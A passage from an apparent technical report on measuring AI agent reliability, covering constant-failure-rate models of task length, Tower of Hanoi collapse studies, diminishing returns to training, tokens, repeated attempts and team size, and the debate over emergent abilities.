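Like the example agent, this one seems to collapse when its results are plotted against the number of disks, here at around ten.

Ord applied the same idea to METR's software tasks in 2025. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and the other horizons follow from it:

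horizon at *p* = half-life × ln *p* / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The second is about a quarter of the first, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise. Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, so agents that fit the model are probably bad at recovering from mistakes.

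People didn't fit it. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. This may be because people are better at repairing their errors, although mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

### Testing for a constant failure rate

A constant step reliability *q* gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes for a simple check. For a task of *L* steps,

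ln(success rate) = *L* × ln *q*

If the line bends downwards, errors become more frequent as the task grows. If it flattens, either errors become less frequent or some instances are easier than others.

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles and none with nine disks. If every move is equally reliable, the first figure implies a reliability of 0.993 per move and a 3% success rate with nine disks. At that rate, there is about a 43% chance that all 25 attempts fail, so a constant error rate is enough to explain the drop. The same reliability implies that half of all ten-disk attempts will go wrong within 104 moves, much as Shojaee and colleagues observed. Errors this early can't be explained by a full context window, but they are consistent with a constant error rate.

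Claude 3.7 Sonnet's collapse is different because a constant error rate per move doesn't explain it. If "nearly every" five-disk puzzle means 95%, a constant rate would give 66% with eight disks, but the model scored near zero. Either it made more errors per move on larger puzzles or it did something else, such as giving up.

Some direct evidence also suggests more errors per move in larger puzzles. Claude typically made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the ten-disk puzzle, so the model went wrong earlier in the same sequence. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the position of the first error varies a lot between attempts and there were 25 or fewer attempts at each level. Zhao's two models also did worse on identical first steps when the whole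 task was longer.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance errors by setting R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable next token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, and they concluded that random sampling wasn't the main cause. But each number of disks has only one standard puzzle, and at temperature zero a model gives almost the same answer every time. The 25 attempts are then close to a single attempt, so the success rate will almost always be 0% or 100%, and the curve will have a cliff whatever causes the errors.

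When instances differ in difficulty, repeated runs of each instance are a better way to check whether the failure rate changes during a run than the curve alone. Zhao shows that if the failure rate is constant within each instance, the chance that two runs of it both succeed (pass^2) equals the single-run success rate at twice the length. In the earlier mixture of instances with step reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, pass^2 at 20 steps and the average success rate at 40 steps are both 0.40. A pass^2 above the success rate at twice the length suggests that the failure rate rises during a run, and a pass^2 below it suggests that the failure rate falls. The check assumes that long tasks contain the same mix of easy and hard instances as short ones, and that their first steps are no harder.

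The choice of method can reverse the conclusion. Ord's later view, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, rests on fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve,

success rate = exp( −(*t*/*s*)^*k* )

where *t* is the task's length and *s* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls during a task if *k* is lower. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. But Zhao cites a separate analysis of METR's runs that used repeated attempts to allow for unequal tasks, and it put *k* above 1, which would mean that the failure rate rises.

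### One move at a time

If a model fails because its answers are too long, asking for a few moves at a time should help. In their Tower of Hanoi experiments, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position, asked for the next few moves, and repeated this until the model finished the puzzle or made a mistake. They ran ten trials at each level from three to ten disks. The model still struggled with about eight disks or more.

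Two copies of the model then took turns proposing the next few moves. They did worse, with failures starting at four disks. They rarely broke the rules, but they often moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, found similar loops when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved the disks by calling a tool. The tool blocked illegal moves and reported each new position, so the models didn't have to track it themselves. Both models started failing at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. With eight disks, when they returned to a position, they continued as they had on an earlier visit about 40% of the time.

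A constant error rate can't explain these loops. Any move in the Tower of Hanoi can be undone, so a model can recover from a single mistake when the tool blocks illegal moves. Su and colleagues suspect that models can recall a complete solution from their training data but have trouble choosing a good move from an unfamiliar position. They ran each model only once per level, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain. The input at every step also included the full history of moves, which may have made repetition more likely.

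*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* took the opposite approach to history, using each call to the model for a single move. A program discarded answers that showed signs of trouble and asked for each move repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

Voting makes an enormous difference at this length. Suppose a model gets a move right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and all its wrong answers agree with each other. With a required lead of *k* votes, the wrong move wins with probability

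1 / ( 1 + (0.99/0.01)^*k* )

A lead of three gives about one wrong move per million and a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%.

So a language model that collapses at eight disks on its own can get past that point as part of a larger system. However, the researchers divided the work into single moves themselves, so their result is evidence of reliable execution, not of planning. A report also has to define the agent, because the model alone, the model with a tool and the model with a voting program are different agents, each with its own performance curve.

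Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) make a related criticism in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They praise the original study's rigour but attribute the cliff, which they call an "agentic gap", to the way the study tested the models.

### Later models

The collapse points from 2025 were measured on models that are now well behind the best. The April 2026 study *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, at up to six levels. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles it attempted, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview more than 70%. Both models, which have since been superseded, stayed reliable at River Crossing, where most of the others often failed from the second level on.

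The models did not collapse in the same order on every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved every level of Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem that most of the others failed from the third level on. But only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, and only DeepSeek solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. Nearly all the models failed Sudoku, even at the first level. If each model had one general limit on complexity, the order should have been more consistent.

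According to the study, real algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually and pattern matching should collapse abruptly, so it treats steep drops as evidence of pattern matching. But an agent that applies the right algorithm with occasional mistakes also collapses abruptly when each level doubles the number of moves. The study gives the formula for this in its description of the Tower of Hanoi. It also defines the collapse threshold as the level where success falls fastest, but every falling curve has such a level, even if the decline is gradual.

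### Finding the cause of a collapse

Six checks follow from these disputes, listed roughly from least to most laborious. Each should change only one thing. Su and colleagues changed the answer format, the feedback and the amount of history together, so it is hard to say why their agents did worse.

1. Verify that every instance has a solution within the permitted number of moves. River Crossing with six pairs has at most 8,192 positions, so a program can search them all in less than a second.

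2. Raise the budget. Calculate how many tokens a correct answer needs, then repeat the levels around the collapse with twice the limit. If the 50% point moves, the limit was part of the cause. If it doesn't, count how often the agent gave up, because extra space is no help to an agent that won't use it.

3. Score partial progress. Agents with step reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.9 will both score zero on ten disks, although the first gets through about 100 moves on average and the second about ten. To estimate the error rate per move, divide the number of first errors by the total number of moves made up to that point, including those from successful runs. If this rate is the same at every level, length alone can explain the collapse. For agents that can undo their moves, the shortest remaining distance to the goal is a better score, since a looping agent can make hundreds of legal moves without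 progress.

4. Allow tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always succeeded, though in only a few trials. A model that can write the program but can't list the 32,767 moves knows the method and fails at carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data. Starting the disks in random legal positions reduces this problem, because the textbook program assumes a complete tower. It also gives each level many different instances, and it separates the number of moves from the number of disks.

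5. Hold the length fixed while varying the planning. In River Crossing, five pairs with three seats can cross in 11 trips, and so can seven pairs with four seats. The second puzzle needs only the repeated shuttle, so a model that solves it but fails the first has trouble with planning, not length. To vary the length instead, ask for solutions with eight disks and with ten, and compare the first 255 moves, which are the same in both.

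6. Read the step records. *LEAD* (2026), a study of the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, has the model write down both its move and the resulting position, so a checker can tell a bad choice from a failure to update the position. In Song and Cai's environments, errors in the record usually came before invalid actions. The experimenter can then repeat the failed step several times by itself, starting from the correct position. If the agent now usually gets it right, the trouble came from the preceding run, perhaps because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. If it keeps failing, the step itself is too hard for it.

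## How to measure diminishing returns

The marginal return is the performance gained by adding one more unit of a resource, such as training, thinking time or agents. It helps a developer decide whether to pay for more. The elasticity is the percentage by which performance rises when the resource grows by 1%. The two measures can lead to different conclusions, and both depend on how the experimenter scores performance and how complex the tasks are.

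### How the scale changes the verdict

Training that halved the example agent's error rate per step, from 3% to 1.5%, doubled its 50% horizon. The last column shows what happens if more training halves the error rate again:

| Step reliability | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.9925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 5-step tasks | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Success on 40-step tasks | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Success on 160-step tasks | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
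| 50% horizon, in steps | 23 | 46 | 92 |

On 5-step tasks, the second halving of the per-step error rate raises the success rate about half as much as the first. On 160-step tasks, the first halving adds 8 percentage points and the second adds 21. The second halving also doubles the horizon again. A developer who tested only short tasks would think the training had nearly stopped helping. Even on the 5-step tasks, though, each halving roughly doubles the odds of success, from 6:1 to 13:1 to 26:1, so returns are roughly constant on a log-odds scale.

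The elasticity also depends on how much training each halving takes. If each halving takes a doubling of total training, the horizon grows in proportion to training, and the elasticity is 1. If each halving takes a tenfold increase in total training, the elasticity is ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.30. The horizon still doubles with each tenfold increase, but going from 1 unit of training to 10 adds 2.6 steps per unit, and going from 10 to 100 adds 0.5. Each unit along a straight line on a logarithmic axis adds less than the one before, though people often read such a line as steady progress.

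Elasticity can fall even while the marginal return rises. On 160-step tasks, the elasticity of success drops from about 3.5 for the first doubling of training to 1.8 for the second, because the first doubling multiplies a tiny success rate by 12. Meanwhile, the gain per unit of training rises from 8 percentage points to 10.

### Small gains per step, large gains per task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests make the progress of language models look slower than it is. Their starting point is a formula for the horizon at success rate *s*:

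horizon = ln *s* / ln *p*

where *p* is the accuracy of a single step. The example agent's horizon comes from the same formula, which assumes that steps are equally reliable and independent and that the model never repairs a mistake. Near perfect accuracy, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/(1 − *p*). Raising *p* by a tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step when *p* is 90%, but almost 8 steps when it is 99%. Step accuracy can therefore improve by smaller and smaller amounts while the horizon keeps doubling.

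The formula doesn't show that step accuracy will keep improving. If it levelled off at 99%, the horizon would level off at 69 steps.

To measure real models, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model is given a word and adds its number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct totals after those two words are 88 and 57. A step counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later steps count as wrong.

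Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them think first. All but the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first step. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains from size did not seem to diminish. Because they had at most four sizes per family, the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law.

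Accuracy also fell as the turns went on, which breaks the formula's first assumption. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Greater size helped models handle long inputs but did not reduce their tendency to make more errors after errors in their earlier answers.

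Reasoning before each answer kept Qwen3 models just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct answers, or because the setup deletes their earlier reasoning. Using a similar number of tokens for a majority vote among quick answers helped Gemma3 12B only slightly.

The last experiment gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none managed more than six. With it, in 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all four. If the error rate per step were constant, GPT-5's result would imply a step accuracy of about 99.99% and Claude's about 99.95%. Almost any short test would miss that difference, but it corresponds to a fivefold difference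 in the length of list the models could handle.

Adding numbers is a narrow task with one correct plan, and Sinha and colleagues call success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Step accuracy may also matter less than the formula implies for agents that can notice and undo mistakes.

### Comparing neighbouring resource levels

The most direct way to measure returns is to run the agent at several resource levels on the same instances, and subtract each instance's result at one level from its result at the next. The average difference is the gain, and the spread of the differences gives its interval. Showing that gains are shrinking takes another subtraction. For mean results *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ at three equally spaced levels,

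change in gain = (*y*₃ − *y*₂) − (*y*₂ − *y*₁) = *y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁

The formula for two agents on shared instances also gives the variance of a gain. The change from one gain to the next has three times that variance if all the levels are equally variable and equally correlated. The change is also usually smaller than the gains. In the example agent's 40-step tasks, the two halvings add 25 and 19 points. Detecting the first gain with 80% power takes about 57 runs per level, while detecting that the second gain is smaller takes about 3,400. Many claims of diminishing returns rest on far fewer runs, so chance could explain them unless the slowdown is large.

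### Fitting curves and predicting larger budgets

A fitted curve uses all the levels at once. For a resource *x*, the usual candidates are

logarithmic: *y* = *a* + *b* ln *x*

power law: *y* = *a* *x*^*b*

saturating: *y* = *c* − *a* e^(−*x*/*s*)

The first two curves rise without limit, which a success rate can't do, and the third levels off at *c*. All three can fit the same few points well, so the experimenter should fit them to results from the smaller budgets and see which best predicts results at the larger ones. Leaving out budgets at random would only test how well each curve predicts results between the measured budgets.

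Berseth's training runs show how much the choice matters. Curves fitted to the average success rates after 0.5, 1 and 1.5 million steps predict the following:

| Curve | At 2 million steps | At 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Logarithmic | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Saturating | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The result at 2 million steps was 0.393. All three predictions were too high, and the saturating curve came closest. That curve has three adjustable numbers, so it passes exactly through the first three data points and only the fourth tests it. The predictions for the fourth differ by less than 3 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence for choosing between the curves. At 10 million steps, however, one curve predicts almost twice as much success as another.

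### Testing for a plateau

A small experiment can easily miss a worthwhile gain, so the lack of a significant gain from extra resources does not show that performance has reached a plateau. Suppose doubling the budget turns 12 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures on the same 100 instances. The gain is 2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −6 to 10.

An equivalence test starts from the hypothesis that there is a meaningful gain, rather than no gain. The experimenter chooses in advance the largest gain that would be too small to matter, perhaps 3 points per doubling, and claims a plateau only if the upper end of the 90% interval for the gain is below it. If the doubling adds nothing on average but still changes the same share of results, the test needs about 1,500 instances to have an 80% chance of showing a plateau.

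Published plateau rules tend to be looser. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the returns to tokens on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, so one long run also gave a result for every smaller budget. They describe growth as weak if it is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

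The researchers present this rule as a convention rather than a test, and on small benchmarks it can't be much more than that. Their FrontierMath set has 12 research-level mathematics problems with five runs of each, so one late success adds 1.7 percentage points. A model meets the rule only if none of its 60 runs first succeeds in the second half of the budget. Even if the runs are independent, finding no late successes in 60 is compatible with a true gain of up to 5 percentage points.

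A flat curve can also come from the test rather than the agent. The longest task in AISI's computer-security set takes people 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, so the set could no longer measure how much better they might be, and their horizon intervals were very wide on the upper side. The opposite problem occurs when every task is too hard. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 stages, and both the oldest and the newest levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have been stuck near the bottom of the scale, whereas the newest, Mythos Preview, completed most of the stages.

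The experimenter can separate these cases by plotting the returns at each complexity level. If success is flat at 98% on easy levels but still rising on hard ones, the test has too few hard levels. If success is flat at 50% on levels that a reference program solves, the agent has probably reached its own limit.

The rules for ending a run also need checking. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly but stopped a run when three answers in a row meant the same thing. Without feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. A bigger token limit could not have helped those runs, since they never reached the existing one. The models may have been unable to find another answer, or they may have needed a prompt to try something different.

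### Why knee-finding always finds a knee

Some experimenters look for a knee, the point where a curve supposedly turns from steep to flat, and stop adding resources there. Satopa, Albrecht and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called Kneedle, described in *Finding a “Kneedle” in a Haystack*. It smooths the data, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, and picks the point farthest above the diagonal. Users can adjust its sensitivity, and *Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (2024) warns that a low threshold makes false positives more likely.

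The method places the knee where the curve's slope equals its average slope over the tested range. Every smooth curve that rises more and more slowly has such a point, whether or not anything changes there. The documentation for kneed, a program that implements the method, uses the curve *y* = 5 − 1/(*x* + 0.1) for *x* from 0 to 1 and reports a knee at *x* = 0.22. Extending the same curve to *x* = 10 moves the knee to 0.9, and extending it to *x* = 100 moves the knee to about 3.

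Using a knee to set a real budget could be expensive, because the knee's position depends on the range tested. Suppose every doubling of tokens adds the same number of points. An experimenter who tests budgets from 1 million to 100 million tokens will find a knee at about 21 million, and one who continues to a billion will find it at about 145 million. On a logarithmic axis the curve is straight and has no knee. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) similarly argues that choosing the number of groups in a dataset by looking for a bend lacks theoretical support and often leads to poor conclusions.

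A stopping point should depend on what the resource costs and what success is worth. One option is to stop at the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* credits this measure to the security company Irregular. The cost per success starts high because short runs rarely succeed, then falls, and eventually rises again as extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. Extending the axis to larger budgets doesn't move the lowest point. But the lowest point can fall at a budget that solves only the easy tasks, so it is best calculated for tasks of similar difficulty.

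### Search time in 62 video games

*Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus* (Nelson, 2016) measured the returns to planning time across 62 simple video games. The agent used Monte Carlo tree search, and Nelson repeatedly doubled the number of futures it simulated before each move, from 1 to 1,024. The agent played each of a game's five levels 5 or 10 times.

The share of games won rose roughly with the logarithm of the simulation budget, apart from a strange dip at 8 simulations. It was about 22% at 30 simulations, the usual limit in a competition based on these games, and levelled off at about 26% at 256. Quadrupling the budget from there brought no clear improvement.

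The agent's play changed even though its win rate stayed flat. With more simulations it survived much longer, and many of its defeats became timeouts. At the largest budgets it lost before time ran out in only 22% of games. Scoring survival instead of victory would therefore have shown much larger returns. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the significance of lasting until time runs out depends on the game. It is an achievement in Pac-Man, but not in a puzzle where the agent has pushed the blocks into a hopeless position and is only waiting.

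Results also varied widely between games, which the average doesn't show. About a dozen games accounted for most of the rise. In more than half of the 62, the agent rarely won at any budget, and in a few it usually won even with a small one. In one game its success rate reached 100% at four simulations. The search looked only ten moves ahead, so the agent couldn't plan a longer winning sequence however many futures it simulated. This was a real plateau for that agent, but a different setting might have removed it.

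### Thinking time and tokens

For language-model agents, researchers often measure the resource in tokens. AISI and Irregular found that success on computer-security tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, so the total cost depends mostly on the number of tasks and repeats.

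McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published budgets with much larger ones. The increases in budget were very unequal, so the last column below converts the average gains to points per doubling:

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
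| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Per doubling of the resource, scores rose more on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, than on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. The raw gains alone would suggest that adding more of the resource barely helps on TerminalBench and helps far more on Humanity's Last Exam. The per-doubling difference may not be reliable, because gains varied a great deal between models, but it shows why a report should state how much the resource grew.

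These success rates count a run as successful if any submission was correct, which suits tasks with an automatic checker. Counting only the first or last submission in runs without feedback lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Token limits also affect the complexity curve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' 80% horizon on security tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon therefore grew about sevenfold with 20 times the tokens, an elasticity of about 0.65. If the longest task still takes 12 hours, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

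More thinking might eventually reduce accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) had two open models think for a set number of tokens on 60 competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 46.5% at 4,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The gain per thousand tokens shrank from about 6 percentage points at the start to half a point between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens.

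That slowdown is large, but the evidence for harm is weaker. Zhou and colleagues report an interval of 0.4 to 1.4 points for the final 0.9-point drop. One problem in 60 is worth 1.7 points, so the interval is too narrow to reflect how much results would vary with other problems. The paper's counts of changed answers also don't match its accuracies. From 8,000 tokens onwards, it reports 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, yet accuracy rose by about a point over the same range.

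### Repeated attempts

When an agent tries the same instance repeatedly, the returns in pass@*k* always diminish. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, each one adds 1 − *p* times as much to pass@*k* as the one before.

Averages over different instances can be misleading. Suppose half the instances have a 50% success rate per attempt and the other half 1%. These are the chances of at least one success:

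| Attempts | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at least once | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

After ten attempts the curve seems to have levelled off just above 50%, because the agent has solved almost all of the easy half. With a hundred attempts, it would solve most of the hard half too. An experimenter could have predicted this by estimating each instance's success rate separately.

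Developers also have to decide whether to continue one long run or start again. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with a baseline that starts afresh each time and keeps the best result. It uses Elo ratings, which express how often one competitor beats another. If one group has *n* independent attempts and the other has *m*, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first group wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). A group with ten times as many attempts wins 10 times out of 11, which is a lead of 400 Elo points. The baseline therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task or its scoring system.

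Liu and colleagues tested four commercial agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as writing faster code for graphics processors, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents improved faster than the baseline at first, but in the combined results all four were improving more slowly than the baseline by the largest budgets, so additional tokens would have done more in a fresh session. They suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then mostly refines it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in an agent that trains other models. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points.

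On one packing puzzle, the agent Kimi Code fell below the baseline rate at 38 million tokens. Three sessions of 33 million tokens beat one session of 100 million by 264 Elo points and ten sessions of 10 million by 355. A lead of 264 means winning about 82% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues say their rule predicted three sessions, but the rule as they state it gives two, because it rounds down and 100 divided by 38 is 2.6.

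They also found that people in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days improved faster than the baseline, by a growing margin. But they used the records of contestants who finished in the top 50, which favours people who improved late.

Splitting a budget across several fresh runs helps more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, counting a success if any run succeeded. Using ten runs raised average success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where some of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one. On tasks that need many steps in a working environment, the ten short runs outperformed the long one only near the largest budgets.

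### Added agents

Several agents can work at the same time, but they also have to coordinate. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) derives a simple approximation for the output of *N* units:

output = *N* / (1 + *cN* + *c*²*N*²)

where *c* measures how much the units get in each other's way. Output peaks at *N* = 1/*c*. If *c* is 0.1, one unit produces 0.9, five produce 2.9, ten produce 3.3 and twenty are back to 2.9. Up to ten, each new unit adds less than the one before. Beyond ten, each one reduces the total, so the returns are negative.

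Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of language-model teams described here, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure and tried to give teams and single agents equal computing budgets. In some teams the agents worked separately, and in others they debated each other, reported to a coordinator or did both.

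The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 0.631, against 0.349 for a single agent, and its members could investigate company filings, news and operations in parallel. In PlanCraft, which involves making items in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Agents working separately scored 0.170, against 0.568 for the single agent. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting, while a team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

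The paper reports the first result as a gain of 80.8% and the second as a loss of 70.0%. Measured in points, however, the loss is larger than the gain (40 versus 28).

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model supports the general pattern, which makes sense because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement. The 45% figure is much less certain, because it comes from dividing the estimated effect of the number of agents, which is indistinguishable from zero, by another estimated effect. There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. On a set of office tasks where one agent scored 0.629, a team that debated scored 0.664. On Terminal-Bench, where one agent scored 0.344, a team with a coordinator scored 0.278.

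The study also used at most four agents per team, so it is more informative about how to organise a team than about the return to each additional member. As late as November 2026, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) noted that few studies of software development had examined team size, coordination overhead and performance together.

To measure the return to each additional agent, an experimenter should keep the team structure fixed and vary only the number of agents. Keeping each agent's budget constant as the team grows shows what a larger team can achieve, while dividing a fixed total among the agents shows whether adding agents uses tokens better than running one agent for longer. If a checker can pick the best result, a team of four should also be compared with the best of four separate attempts by one agent. This is harder to beat than a single run, uses about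 as many tokens as the team, and needs no coordination.

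## Whether abilities jump as agents are scaled up

Adding a resource may also have no effect for a long time and then suddenly improve performance. If an ability appears only above a certain model size, performance will stay flat across small models, and a developer who extrapolates from them will stop scaling up too early. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often language models gain abilities this way.

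### The claim and the metric objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper collects dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose well above it. GPT-3 models, for instance, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

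A flat performance curve can be misleading. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored at chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested changes. Google's PaLM later did well on the test without those changes, but only when it was scaled up from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

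In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates many of these jumps. They assume that a model's loss per token, which is −ln of the probability it gives the right token, falls smoothly with the number of parameters *N*:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^(−*a*)

where *a* and *c* are positive constants. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), and the chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is e^(−*L* × loss). This is the example agent's formula with tokens as steps. If each tenfold increase in size halves the loss, a five-token answer gives these results:

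| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens right, out of five | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Chance that all five are right | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The first row rises steadily, but in the second it looks as if an ability appears at around 10 billion parameters. A small test set makes the jump look sharper, because the smallest model would get only about one question in 3,000 right.

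Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes. Accuracy at four-digit addition seemed to jump, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell gradually. With more test questions, even the small models got some answers exactly right. The researchers also took image-compressing networks whose error fell smoothly with size and counted only the images with an error below a cutoff. Measured this way, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

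These experiments are good evidence that scoring can produce a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent. This is harder to interpret, because we would expect the same result if most of the tests used those two measures anyway. They add that about 220 tasks, 40 measures and 10 model families allow so many combinations that some jumps would appear by chance. (They put the number at about a million, but these figures multiply to 88,000.) They don't claim that abilities never emerge.

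### Answers to the objection

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, finding that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models whose scores stayed at chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 45% to 55% on every question, its score goes from 0 to 100%.

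*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives a stronger answer by plotting performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. Scores on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar benchmark, began to rise only once the loss fell below a certain value. The same turning point appeared in two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

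The score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench is also rough, because it depends heavily on how flat the curve is outside the jump. For a rising curve, it is the difference between the best and worst results, divided by the square root of the median squared change between neighbouring model sizes. Results of 10%, 20%, 30% and 90% score only 8, although the last step adds 60 points. Results of 10%, 10.1%, 10.2% and 90% would score 800.

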